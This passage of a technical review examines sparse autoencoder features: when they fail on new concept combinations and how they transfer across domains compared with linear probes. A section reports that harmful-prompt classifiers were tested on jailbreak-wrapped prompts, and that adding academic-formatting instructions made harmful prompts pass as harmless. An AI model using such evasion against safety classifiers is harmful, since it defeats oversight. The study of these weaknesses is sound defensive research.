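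The three rules give identical scores on the training texts, so with the same decoder they also have the same training loss. Each has an F1 of 1 for Christmas on those texts, but only the first is active on the test texts. The third gives Christmas no weight and responds to its companion, snow, whenever July is absent. Testing on more text of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because that text would contain the same pairs.

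Training can favor features that mix a concept with another that often appears alongside it, for example when L0 is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that this mixing persists when the concepts' directions overlap slightly, as they do in superposition.

### Linearly represented but not linearly readable

A concept is linearly represented if it adds a fixed direction to the activation vector, scaled by the concept's strength. It is linearly readable if taking the dot product of the activation vector with a fixed vector recovers that strength. Garg and colleagues distinguish the two properties because the first doesn't guarantee the second.

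With more concepts than dimensions, a reading can be perfect on the training pairs and wrong on the new one. Suppose the directions for the three concepts lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart: Christmas is $(2, 0)$, snow is $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and July is $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The task is to detect texts in which Christmas has a strength above 0.5. The vector $(0.5, 0.29)$ has a dot product of 1 with Christmas, 0 with snow and −0.5 with July, so it reads

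$$s_{\text{Christmas}} - 0.5\, s_{\text{July}}.$$

The reading equals the strength of Christmas for texts with Christmas and snow, and is never positive for texts with snow and July. A threshold of 0.5 therefore makes no mistakes on the training pairs. But if Christmas and July both have a strength of 0.6, the reading is only 0.3 and the detector misses the text. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the detector misses half of the texts it should find and raises no false alarms, so its accuracy is 75%. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also derive the accuracy for other angles, and in their setting the errors are always misses.

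Another vector wouldn't solve the problem, because to measure Christmas alone it would have to be perpendicular to both snow and July, and in a plane only the zero vector is. But the strengths can still be recovered from the activation vector if they can't be negative and at most two concepts are present. A point between the directions for Christmas and July can then only be a sum of those two, and solving for their strengths gives the right answer, 0.6 each.

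Compressed sensing is the theory of this kind of recovery, in which a few measurements determine many unknowns because most of the unknowns are zero. It requires a dictionary that gives clearly different vectors for different sparse lists of strengths. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use known bounds to compare the two ways of reading a million concepts, 100 of which are present at once. Nonlinear recovery needs about

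$$100 \ln\frac{10^6}{100} \approx 920$$

dimensions, and linear recovery needs about

$$\frac{100^2}{\ln 100}\,\ln\frac{10^6}{100} \approx 20{,}000.$$

A typical language model has activation vectors with 4,096 entries, enough for the first but far too few for the second.

Both figures are rough because they assume the unknown constants in the bounds equal 1. The linear bound also requires a small error on every possible combination. Vompa shows that with random directions, a typical combination needs a number of dimensions that grows in proportion to the number of active concepts, not its square. But because of the constants in Vompa's formula, keeping errors below 0.5 with 99% probability takes about 15,000 dimensions in the same example, so linear reading might still fail in a model with 4,096.

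Training can also give similar directions, rather than random ones, to concepts that often occur together, such as Christmas and December. The interference between them then makes each easier to detect when they appear together. Without that interference from December, Christmas may be harder to detect in a text about Christmas in July.

### One pass or many

An SAE's encoder performs amortized inference, meaning it applies one fixed rule to every input, whereas sparse coding solves a separate optimization problem for each input. The amortization gap is the difference between the encoder's activations and the best sparse activations for the same input.

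*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an ordinary SAE encoder must have such a gap when there are more concepts than dimensions and at least two can be present at once. This holds even where compressed sensing guarantees exact recovery. As the Christmas example shows, the encoder computes each score from a single dot product, and no single set of weights can cancel the effect of every other concept that might be present.

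FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, is a standard method for sparse coding. Given a dictionary $D$ and an activation vector $x$, it finds the activations $a$ that minimize

$$\tfrac12\|x - Da\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1.$$

This is essentially the loss of a ReLU SAE, but with the dictionary fixed and the activations as the unknowns. The method works as follows:

1. Set all activations to zero.
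2. Subtract the current reconstruction from $x$, which leaves the residual.
3. Take the dot product of the residual with every decoder direction, and change each activation by $\eta$ times the result, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
4. Move every activation towards zero by $\eta\lambda$, stopping at zero.
5. Push the activations a little further in the direction of their latest change, which speeds up the search, and return to step 2.

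It usually takes 100 to 300 rounds. The next table tracks the text in which Christmas and July both have a strength of 0.6, with $\eta = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. For simplicity, it leaves out step 5 and sets negative activations to zero.

| Round | Christmas | Snow | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Final | 0.59 | 0 | 0.58 |

July gets no activation in the first round because its direction is perpendicular to the activation vector. After the method subtracts part of Christmas, the residual points more towards July, so later rounds activate it. The penalty shrinks activations, which causes the small shortfall from 0.6. FISTA uses nothing from the training data except the dictionary, so it should not favor familiar combinations.

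In practice the dictionary is unknown, so classical dictionary learning alternates between running FISTA on the data with the current dictionary and adjusting the dictionary's directions to reduce the reconstruction error.

### Accuracy as the number of concepts grows

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared these methods on artificial activation vectors made from 50 to 10,000 known concepts, with ten present at a time. Whenever the first concept was present, the other nine concepts came from the first half of the list in training and from the second half in the test. A classifier trained on each method's activations predicted whether the first concept's strength was above 0.5. They also computed a recovery score by matching features to concepts and averaging the correlations between the matched pairs, so a perfect method would score 1.

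FISTA with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on the new combinations at every size. Its recovery was at least 0.95 in the main results, though the paper's conclusion gives a minimum of 0.83. Either way, a method with the right dictionary can solve the problem.

Classical dictionary learning did well with up to 500 concepts, reaching 92% on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With more concepts it did worse than the probe, and its recovery dropped to about 0.3 at 10,000 concepts. It did about equally badly on familiar combinations, so the problem was learning the dictionary rather than handling new combinations. The SAEs did clearly worse on new combinations than on familiar ones, and their activations were no more useful for classification than the original vectors.

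Additional training data helped classical dictionary learning much more than it helped the SAEs. With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, increasing the training inputs from 100 to 1,000 raised dictionary learning's recovery from about 0.5 to 0.98. ReLU and Top-K SAEs leveled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 inputs, and the JumpReLU SAE's recovery fell below 0.1.

The results for large numbers of concepts are less informative because those experiments used only 5,000 training inputs. With 10,000 concepts and ten present in each input, the average concept appeared in only five inputs. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical result that the number of samples needed to learn a dictionary grows at least as fast as the square of the dictionary's size. Any method would probably have failed with so few inputs, whereas SAEs for language models often train on billions of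 activation vectors.

### Is the dictionary or the encoder at fault?

To separate the two possible causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. Recovery mostly stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, roughly the same as with the original encoder, while classical dictionary learning on the same data reached 0.75 to 0.95. Starting FISTA from the SAE's activations did not change the final result. With 5,000 concepts, a better choice of $\lambda$ raised recovery from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, still far below the 0.95 that FISTA reached with the true dictionary.

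The new encoder didn't help because many of the learned directions pointed the wrong way, although their lengths were right. With 100 concepts, the directions from classical dictionary learning had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true ones, while most SAEs leveled off lower. With 5,000 concepts, both methods reached only about 0.2 to 0.35. Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the failure more to the dictionary than to the encoder, since even exact sparse coding can't recover concepts from the wrong directions.

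The Top-K SAE fits this conclusion less well. With 100 concepts, its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA using them scored 0.87 on recovery for new combinations. The SAE's own activations scored less than half that in the experiment on training data, which suggests that its encoder was the main problem. The paper is inconsistent about whether the Top-K dictionary remains this good with thousands of concepts.

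The encoder also failed by itself in the three-concept test, where an SAE trained with the true strengths as labels still failed on the new pair. Adding a hidden layer of 256 units to an SAE's encoder let it recover the familiar pairs almost perfectly, but it treated every input with the new pair as if it contained a familiar one. A more powerful encoder can fit the training combinations better without learning a rule that works for others. The encoder and decoder can therefore each cause the failure, and repairing only one may not be enough.

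A bad dictionary can still be a useful starting point. With 100 concepts, classical dictionary learning reached a recovery of 0.94 within five rounds of updates when it started from the Top-K SAE's dictionary, compared with about 50 rounds from a random start. With 5,000 concepts or more, the advantage disappeared.

Better inference during training doesn't reliably help either. Vompa built an SAE that starts with a Top-K encoder and then refines its activations over several rounds. Using 16 rounds raised the explained variance from 70% to 76% on the image model CLIP, but on the language model Qwen3-4B it left reconstruction unchanged and made the model's predictions slightly worse. Matching Pursuit SAEs are another example, since they had good reconstruction but poor F1 on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data.

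Valentin and colleagues view SAE dictionaries more favorably. They adapted K-SVD, a classical dictionary-learning algorithm, to run on millions of activation vectors. K-SVD alternates between choosing a few directions for each input and updating each direction to fit the errors on the inputs that use it. On Gemma-2-2B, its dictionaries performed about as well as SAE dictionaries on five of six SAEBench measures and worse on the sixth, automated interpretability. Valentin and colleagues take the similar scores as a sign that SAEs find strong dictionaries. But two methods can score similarly because both are far from the true directions, as SAEs and classical dictionary learning were in the test with 5,000 artificial concepts. SAEBench can't rule this out because nobody knows the true directions in Gemma.

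### Evidence from real text

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested classical dictionary learning on two language models, using eight text classification datasets from SAEBench. The dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B had 16,384 directions. The table shows accuracy averaged over the datasets and three seeds.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| Classical dictionary learning | 95.79% | 92.38% |
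| Linear probe | 95.62% | 92.21% |
| SAE | 94.63% | 92.21% |

On Gemma, classical dictionary learning beat the Top-K SAE on all eight datasets and the probe on six. Its average lead over the probe was fewer than two texts in 1,000.

The results on these datasets show that sparse coding with a learned dictionary is practical on real activation vectors, but they don't test new combinations of concepts because the datasets don't withhold any. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public natural-language benchmark that tests new combinations, so the failure they found in artificial data has yet to be shown on natural text.

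The nearest evidence comes from familiar combinations of concepts. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) placed up to five adjectives before a noun in sentences such as "This is a yellow shovel". They checked which of the features active on the noun alone stayed active on it after the adjectives were added. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features for "shovel" should stay active, but adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the noun's features, and more adjectives switched off more of them. In artificial data, by contrast, sufficiently wide SAEs kept nearly all of each concept's features when two concepts were combined.

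Absorption could explain some of the losses, if a feature for yellow tools replaced one for tools in general. Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause, because even Matryoshka SAEs showed similar losses. Interference from the adjective's direction also seemed too weak to explain them. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, so the network may already have used some of them. The experiment counted all of a noun's features, not just the one that best matches it, so a good "shovel" feature might survive more often than these figures suggest.

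A test of new combinations in text needs familiar combinations as a baseline, since a feature may miss "Christmas in July" for the same reason that it misses an ordinary phrase. One way to run the test is to train two SAEs on equal amounts of text, but remove every passage that mentions both Christmas and July from the training data of one. Suppose the Christmas feature in that SAE has a recall of 0.90 on familiar combinations and 0.50 on Christmas in July, while the corresponding feature in the other SAE has recalls of 0.90 and 0.80. Recall drops by 0.40 in the first SAE and by 0.10 in the second, so withholding the combination accounts for 0.30 of the first drop. The network itself will probably have seen the combination, so this tests only whether the SAE generalizes.

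Without a second SAE, a researcher can still withhold the pair from the labeled examples used to choose the feature. This is a weaker test, but it can reveal that a feature chosen to detect Christmas actually detects snow.

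## Testing a feature as a detector in a new domain

A feature chosen for detecting complaints in restaurant reviews may also have to detect them in letters to a hospital. Researchers have tested many features on new domains, usually against a linear probe, and the probe has usually done at least as well.

### Why a sparse rule might carry over

There is a good theoretical reason to expect features to transfer. If a rule depends on only a few things, a new domain can upset it only by changing those things. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, turned this intuition into a theorem. Each input is a list of $n$ variables, and a rule is $k$-sparse if it depends on at most $k$ of them. Let $f$ be the true rule, $h$ a rule that fits the training examples, and $A$ the set of variables that either rule uses. Suppose that both rules are $k$-sparse and that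 the number of training examples is at least

$$m \ge C\,\frac{d + k\log n}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the rules are once their $k$ variables are fixed. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $k$-sparse rule that fits all the training examples has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on any test data where the variables in $A$ have the same joint distribution as in training. The other variables can change in any way at all.

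The proof starts from a standard learning-theory bound on how often $h$ and $f$ disagree on the training distribution. Both rules depend only on the variables in $A$, so if those variables have the same distribution in the test data, $h$ and $f$ disagree equally often there.

The set $A$ has to include the variables of the learned rule as well as those of the true one. Suppose every training photograph of a cat or dog has a red pixel in the top left corner. A rule that names the animal correctly when this pixel is red, but swaps cats and dogs when it is yellow, fits the training data perfectly and is wrong on every photograph with a yellow pixel.

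The training and test distributions can also differ, as long as, for some fixed $r$, any pattern of the variables in $A$ that makes up a share $p \ge \varepsilon$ of the test data makes up at least $rp$ of the training data. With $r = 0.2$, a pattern found in 10% of the test inputs must occur in at least 2% of the training inputs. The number of examples needed is then slightly more than $1/r$ times the number needed when the distributions match.

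The theorem takes the list of variables as given, which is a large assumption when applying it to an SAE. Aaronson and colleagues discuss a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green until some future date and blue afterwards. To people who think in terms of grue, "green" is the complicated rule, because they need a date to define it. Whether a rule is sparse therefore depends on the starting variables. If SAE features are the variables, only testing can establish that the concept is a simple function of a few of them and that those few behave similarly in both domains, as the theorem requires.

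A similar guarantee holds for linear probes, because Aaronson and colleagues extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few directions instead of a few variables, and a probe depends on only one direction. But the guarantee requires more data for a probe. The term $d + k\log n$ is about 14 for a threshold on one of 131,072 features, while the term that replaces it is about 4,100 for a probe on activation vectors with 4,096 entries. The theory therefore gives SAE features an advantage when labels are scarce, but it doesn't imply that they will transfer better when labels are plentiful.

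An experiment with US census data shows how sparsity can help when the variables are meaningful. Aaronson and colleagues trained classifiers on data from California to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on data from Texas. A penalty controlled how many of the 711 columns each classifier used.

| Columns used | Accuracy, California | Accuracy, Texas |
|---|---|---|
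| 8 | 0.825 | 0.817 |
| 102 | 0.875 | 0.868 |
| 702 | 0.876 | 0.773 |

The densest classifier lost no accuracy in California but almost ten percentage points in Texas. The sparsest one lost almost no accuracy when transferred, but it wasn't very accurate in either state. The dense classifiers had many ways to make errors because more than half of the columns came from other prediction tasks and may have had little to do with income.

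### How to run the test

The test resembles the search for a feature with held-out data, except that the held-out data come from somewhere else:

1. Choose the feature and its threshold using labeled examples from one domain.
2. Freeze both, and measure precision and recall on labeled examples from each of the other domains.
3. Train a linear probe on the same examples from the first domain, freeze it, and test it on the same new examples.
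4. Repeat the search for a feature in each new domain, using some of that domain's labels, and score the winner on the rest.

The probe shows whether the activation vectors contain a direction that transfers, and the repeated search shows whether the SAE has a better feature for the new domain than the one first selected.

Freezing the threshold matters because a feature's activations can shrink in a new domain and still rank inputs correctly. Suppose the feature's activation is about 6 on complaints in reviews and 1 on other sentences, so the researcher sets the threshold at 3. In the hospital letters, the activation is 2.5 on complaints and 0.5 on the rest. The AUROC is still 1, but the detector misses every complaint. AUROC alone can't reveal this failure, and several of the studies below report only AUROC.

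Testing a feature in a new domain requires labeled examples from that domain. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies SAEs to vectors that describe places on the Earth's surface, distinguishes a change in the inputs from a change in how the target relates to them. Unlabeled data can reveal only the first. For example, if "discharge" means leaving hospital in one set of letters and a symptom in another, a score for unfamiliar inputs may not detect the difference.

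### Can this question be answered?

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on a fairly abstract concept, whether a question can be answered. They used instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and public SAEs with about 131,000 features. What makes a question unanswerable differs across their five datasets.

| Dataset | Typical unanswerable question |
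|---|---|
| SQuAD | The passage doesn't contain the answer |
| IDK | The same, in a similar style |
| BoolQ | A yes-or-no question paired with the passage from a similar example |
| Equations | The expression includes a variable with no given value |
| Celebrities | The question asks for the age of someone who isn't famous |

The researchers searched for single features on 2,000 SQuAD examples, using activations on the last token, and fitted a scale and a cutoff for each of the best features. They also trained linear probes on the same examples. At layer 31, the best features were about 80% accurate on SQuAD and the probes about 90%.

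Neither method was reliable across the other datasets. Several features and the probe did well on the equations. A few of the top features matched the probe on IDK, and a few did well on the celebrities, where the probe did badly. The features did badly on BoolQ. When Heindrich and colleagues chose features and trained probes on BoolQ instead, transfer was often considerably worse. They suspect that the dataset's quality is the cause, since all its unanswerable questions come from the same kind of mismatch.

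Larger groups of features were more accurate on SQuAD, but on the other datasets they were no better than the best single feature.

At layer 20, the features found on SQuAD mostly transferred worse, but Heindrich and colleagues discovered that the same SAE had good features for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrities. The search on SQuAD had missed them. The researchers conclude that the usual way of finding features can fail even when good ones are available.

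The features it missed may not represent answerability, though. In the celebrity dataset, a feature for famous people would separate the two groups perfectly, and Heindrich and colleagues suspect that special features for knowledge about celebrities are involved. A feature for undefined variables could do the same for the equations. The network may have several narrower concepts instead of a single concept of answerability. In that case the SAE isn't at fault, and a researcher who wants to detect unanswerable questions in general needs labels from many domains.

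### SAE features against probes on 113 tasks

Measuring how often features beat probes requires testing more than one concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared them on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing places in Manhattan or guessing whether a headline made the front page. To test SAE features, the paper used k-sparse probing on Gemma-2-9B, with the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes. It compared this with five methods that use the activation vectors directly, including logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks.

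Kantamneni and colleagues imitated someone who picks the method that scores best on validation data. They made this choice once from the five ordinary methods alone and once with the SAE probes added, then compared the AUROC of the two choices on test data. Reporting the best test score would have overstated how well the SAE probes perform, because there were so many to choose from.

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. They then made the tasks harder in three ways:

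- Scarce data: from 1,024 training examples down to 2.
- Unbalanced classes: between 5% and 95% of the examples in the positive class.
- Wrong labels: up to half of the training labels flipped. This also spoils the validation data, so here they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

SAE probes did not improve results on average in any of these conditions. This is most surprising for scarce data, where the theory gives sparse rules an advantage. Perhaps few of the 113 concepts are simple functions of a few features. Probes may also need far fewer examples than the worst-case bound suggests, because training penalizes large weights.

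A single feature did have an advantage in judging whether sentences are grammatical, a task with poor labels. A vote among three language models disagreed with the dataset's labels on 25% of 1,000 examples. On those disputed examples, a feature for ungrammatical text agreed with the models much more often than logistic regression did. A rule with one feature can't easily learn an annotator's mistakes. But the feature's accuracy over all the examples was about the same as logistic regression's, so it must have done worse where the labels were right.

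Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes in new domains by changing the inputs of eight tasks. They translated three into other languages, altered names or swapped historical figures for cartoon characters in three more, and used existing harder versions of the last two. They trained the probes on the original data and tested them on 300 changed examples per task. Logistic regression generally did better than the SAE probe.

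To see why, they looked at the top eight features for three tasks where the SAE probe had transferred badly. Some of these features might have been related to the task only by accident, so they had a language model rank the features by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the least relevant. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third seemed to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the change of domain.

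The other possibility was that relevant features don't transfer, as happened in a task to detect the phrase "living room". A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. Kantamneni and colleagues had the phrase translated into 15 languages, and the feature was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French one.

This feature fails the conditions of the sparsity theorem. A rule that finds living rooms in both languages must use at least one other feature, which is active on the French phrase. If that feature was never active in the English training text, the training data contained no evidence that it mattered. The description is accurate for English text, so checking only English examples would give no reason to doubt it.

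### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on detecting prompts that ask the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B for harmful help, a task that matters in practice. They expected SAEs to do well because they thought a probe on a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data than a dense probe, which uses the whole activation vector.

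They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other collections, including harmless requests that look harmful. To make the test harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks and some harmful-looking text in harmless tasks, such as counting its words. The training set had four jailbreaks and the new-domain set had two others, and the harmless tasks also differed.

| Detector | Original domain | New domain |
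|---|---|---|
| Dense linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Best single feature | Clearly worse | Clearly worse |
| About 20 features | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the dense probe |

The third row is the most damaging result because its detectors would have passed ordinary held-out testing. They did well on held-out prompts from the original domain but transferred worse than the dense probe.

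The SAEs caused part of the gap to the dense probe. They were first trained on general text, and training them further on conversations closed about half the gap. This agrees with the earlier finding that an SAE trained on chat data reconstructed the refusal direction much better. A dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also transferred worse than one trained on the original activations. The probe trained on reconstructions wasn't limited to a few features, so the SAE must have lost some of the information about harmful intent.

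The comparison slightly favored the dense probe, as Smith and colleagues point out. While inspecting the SAE features, they noticed that one that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two groups, because only the harmless prompts included questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Without the SAE, the dense probe might have relied on these differences and transferred worse.

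### Transfer across languages

The evidence from other languages is more favorable. Templeton and colleagues found that features of Claude 3 Sonnet were multilingual and also responded to images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. The English-only "living room" feature is therefore not typical of every SAE.

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024), in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. They tested the classifiers on versions translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The classifier that used SAE features had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one that used the activation vectors. This difference was larger than on the untranslated prompts.

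They describe these results as preliminary, and their baseline may have been too weak. They summarized each prompt by taking the maximum of each feature, and of each entry of the activation vector, over all tokens. This makes sense for features, which are mostly zero and respond to particular things, but a single entry of an activation vector has no such meaning, so its maximum is hard to use. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a stronger baseline mattered on 60 of their tasks. SAE probes that used the maximum over tokens beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to and selected between single-token and all-token versions of both methods.

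The choice of data also affected the outcome. The SAE was trained mostly on biology text, and features worked best when the data for the network, the SAE and the classifier either all marked conversation turns or all left them unmarked. The activation vectors did slightly better than the features on prompts written by people.

The features also revealed a weakness in both classifiers. One feature responded to instructions about academic formatting, which usually came with harmless prompts in the synthetic data. When Bricken, Marcus and colleagues added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both classifiers classified almost all of them as harmless. The classifier that scored well on translated text therefore still failed when the inputs changed in a different way.

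In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied toxic text detection in five languages. They added up each feature's activations over a text, recorded only whether the total exceeded 1, and trained logistic regression on all the features at once. Classifiers trained on English scored 15% to 20% lower in F1 on other languages than classifiers trained on those languages. Translating the texts into English first didn't help.

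The SAE classifiers reached higher scores than last-token probes, but their results varied more between languages. Classifiers restricted to the 10 to 50 most relevant features scored higher on average than those using the full set, although their best scores were lower. As with the biology classifier, the comparison with probes isn't quite fair, because the SAE method used every token and the probe only one. Gallifant and colleagues leave shifts such as news to social media for future work. A classifier with thousands of features can transfer well even if none of them would work alone, so neither study shows that a single feature keeps its meaning across languages.

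### Transfer to new styles of image

Sketches and paintings of the same objects make it easy to change the domain of an image while keeping the concept. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ImageNet photographs for three image models. They trained linear classifiers on the SAE features and on the original vectors, and tested both on four other collections with ImageNet classes. The table gives accuracy in percent, without and with the SAE.

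| Images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 83.2 → 83.8 | 79.7 → 81.9 | 80.1 → 78.3 |
| New photographs | 75.0 → 75.5 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 68.6 → 66.4 |
| Sketches | 62.2 → 63.4 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 28.8 → 25.4 |
| Deliberately hard photographs | 58.2 → 61.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 5.0 → 2.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2 → 66.3 | 57.5 → 55.8 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

The table only partly supports Olson and colleagues' conclusion that SAE features improve generalization. The SAE helped in five of the 12 comparisons on new collections and hurt in seven. For DINOv2, the large loss on artistic images outweighs the three gains, so average accuracy on the new collections falls by about one percentage point. ResNet's features transferred worst, and Olson and colleagues think this is because it was trained only on ImageNet.

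There is separate evidence that a change of style affects SAE features. Karmacharya and colleagues' method compares an image's active features with those typical of its class. It was also the best on average at spotting images of familiar classes whose appearance had changed. This is useful for flagging such images, but it means that the features active on a class change noticeably with the style of the picture. A detector for the class would need features that stay much the same across styles.

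SAEs made for one field may transfer better to new data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues review earlier studies and find that SAEs trained on general data often fail to carry concepts across domains, while those for medical questions and pathology images have been more stable. This fits the language experiments, where extra biology text and chat data helped. Another possible explanation is that two sets of pathology images differ less from each other than reviews do from hospital letters.

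### What poor transfer counts against

Smith and colleagues gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority in response to their results. They also cite other disappointing attempts to use SAEs to remove knowledge from models and to steer them. They think a technique that finds a network's true concepts should be useful for a task as important as detecting harmful intent, and that the size of the gap suggests their SAEs hadn't found the right concepts. They don't claim to know why. The network may have no single concept of harmful intent, or it may have one that the SAE failed to learn.

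Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that such experiments test the separate claim that classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That claim could be false even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts people understand. The results would then count against a hope about interpretability in general. Smith and colleagues partly agree, writing that they are no longer sure even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe in a new domain.

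The objection explains why an SAE might not win, but it explains less convincingly why single features lost by so much. If the SAE had a feature that closely matched harmful intent, that feature should at least have fitted the training data. A member of the DeepMind team made a similar point in reply to Marks, saying that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable.

Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to remove those irrelevant to the task. For example, a researcher could remove gender features from a classifier of professions, even if gender and profession are correlated in all the available data. In early results, removing irrelevant features gave Kantamneni and colleagues only small gains, and Marks acknowledges that simply deleting gendered words also works well in the profession example.

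Another commenter on the DeepMind post suggested that a feature might transfer badly because it has been misnamed. The network might have a concept, "schmarmful intent", that matches people's idea of harmful intent on nearly all the training prompts but differs elsewhere. A feature for that concept would transfer badly as a detector of harmful intent but would still be an accurate part of a description of the network. The commenter suggests testing whether the feature predicts the network's behavior, such as whether the network will refuse a request. If the feature predicts refusals in the new domain but not harmful intent, it is a sound feature with the wrong name.

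The poor results in detection fit the view of Peng, Movva and colleagues that SAEs are more useful for discovery. The studies above include several discoveries, such as the question marks and the academic formatting. Kantamneni and colleagues found another in a dataset of human- and AI-written text, where a punctuation feature had an AUROC of 0.82 because the AI texts more often ended with a period.

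Kantamneni and colleagues also found the same flaw without the SAE, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and reading the highest-scoring examples. But in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* (2025), Kantamneni and Engels say that the SAE made such flaws much easier to find, and they doubt that the probe would reveal the second or third most important pattern. With an SAE, someone can inspect many features separately, instead of the single direction that a probe gives for the whole task.

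Work from 2026 hasn't settled the dispute. Aaronson and colleagues strengthen the case for sparse rules, but only where someone already has the right variables. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* used SAE features to estimate where a model's predictions can be trusted outside the region it was trained on. The features improved on the original vectors for some prediction targets, but not for elevation. The study recommends checking the estimates against held-out errors for every new target.

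If a researcher has labeled examples of complaints, a linear probe is the better default, and a feature is worth using as a detector only if it outperforms the probe on the hospital letters. The SAE is more useful before there are any labels. For instance, it may help the researcher find a kind of complaint in the letters that nobody thought to look for, which they can then label and add to the probe's training data.
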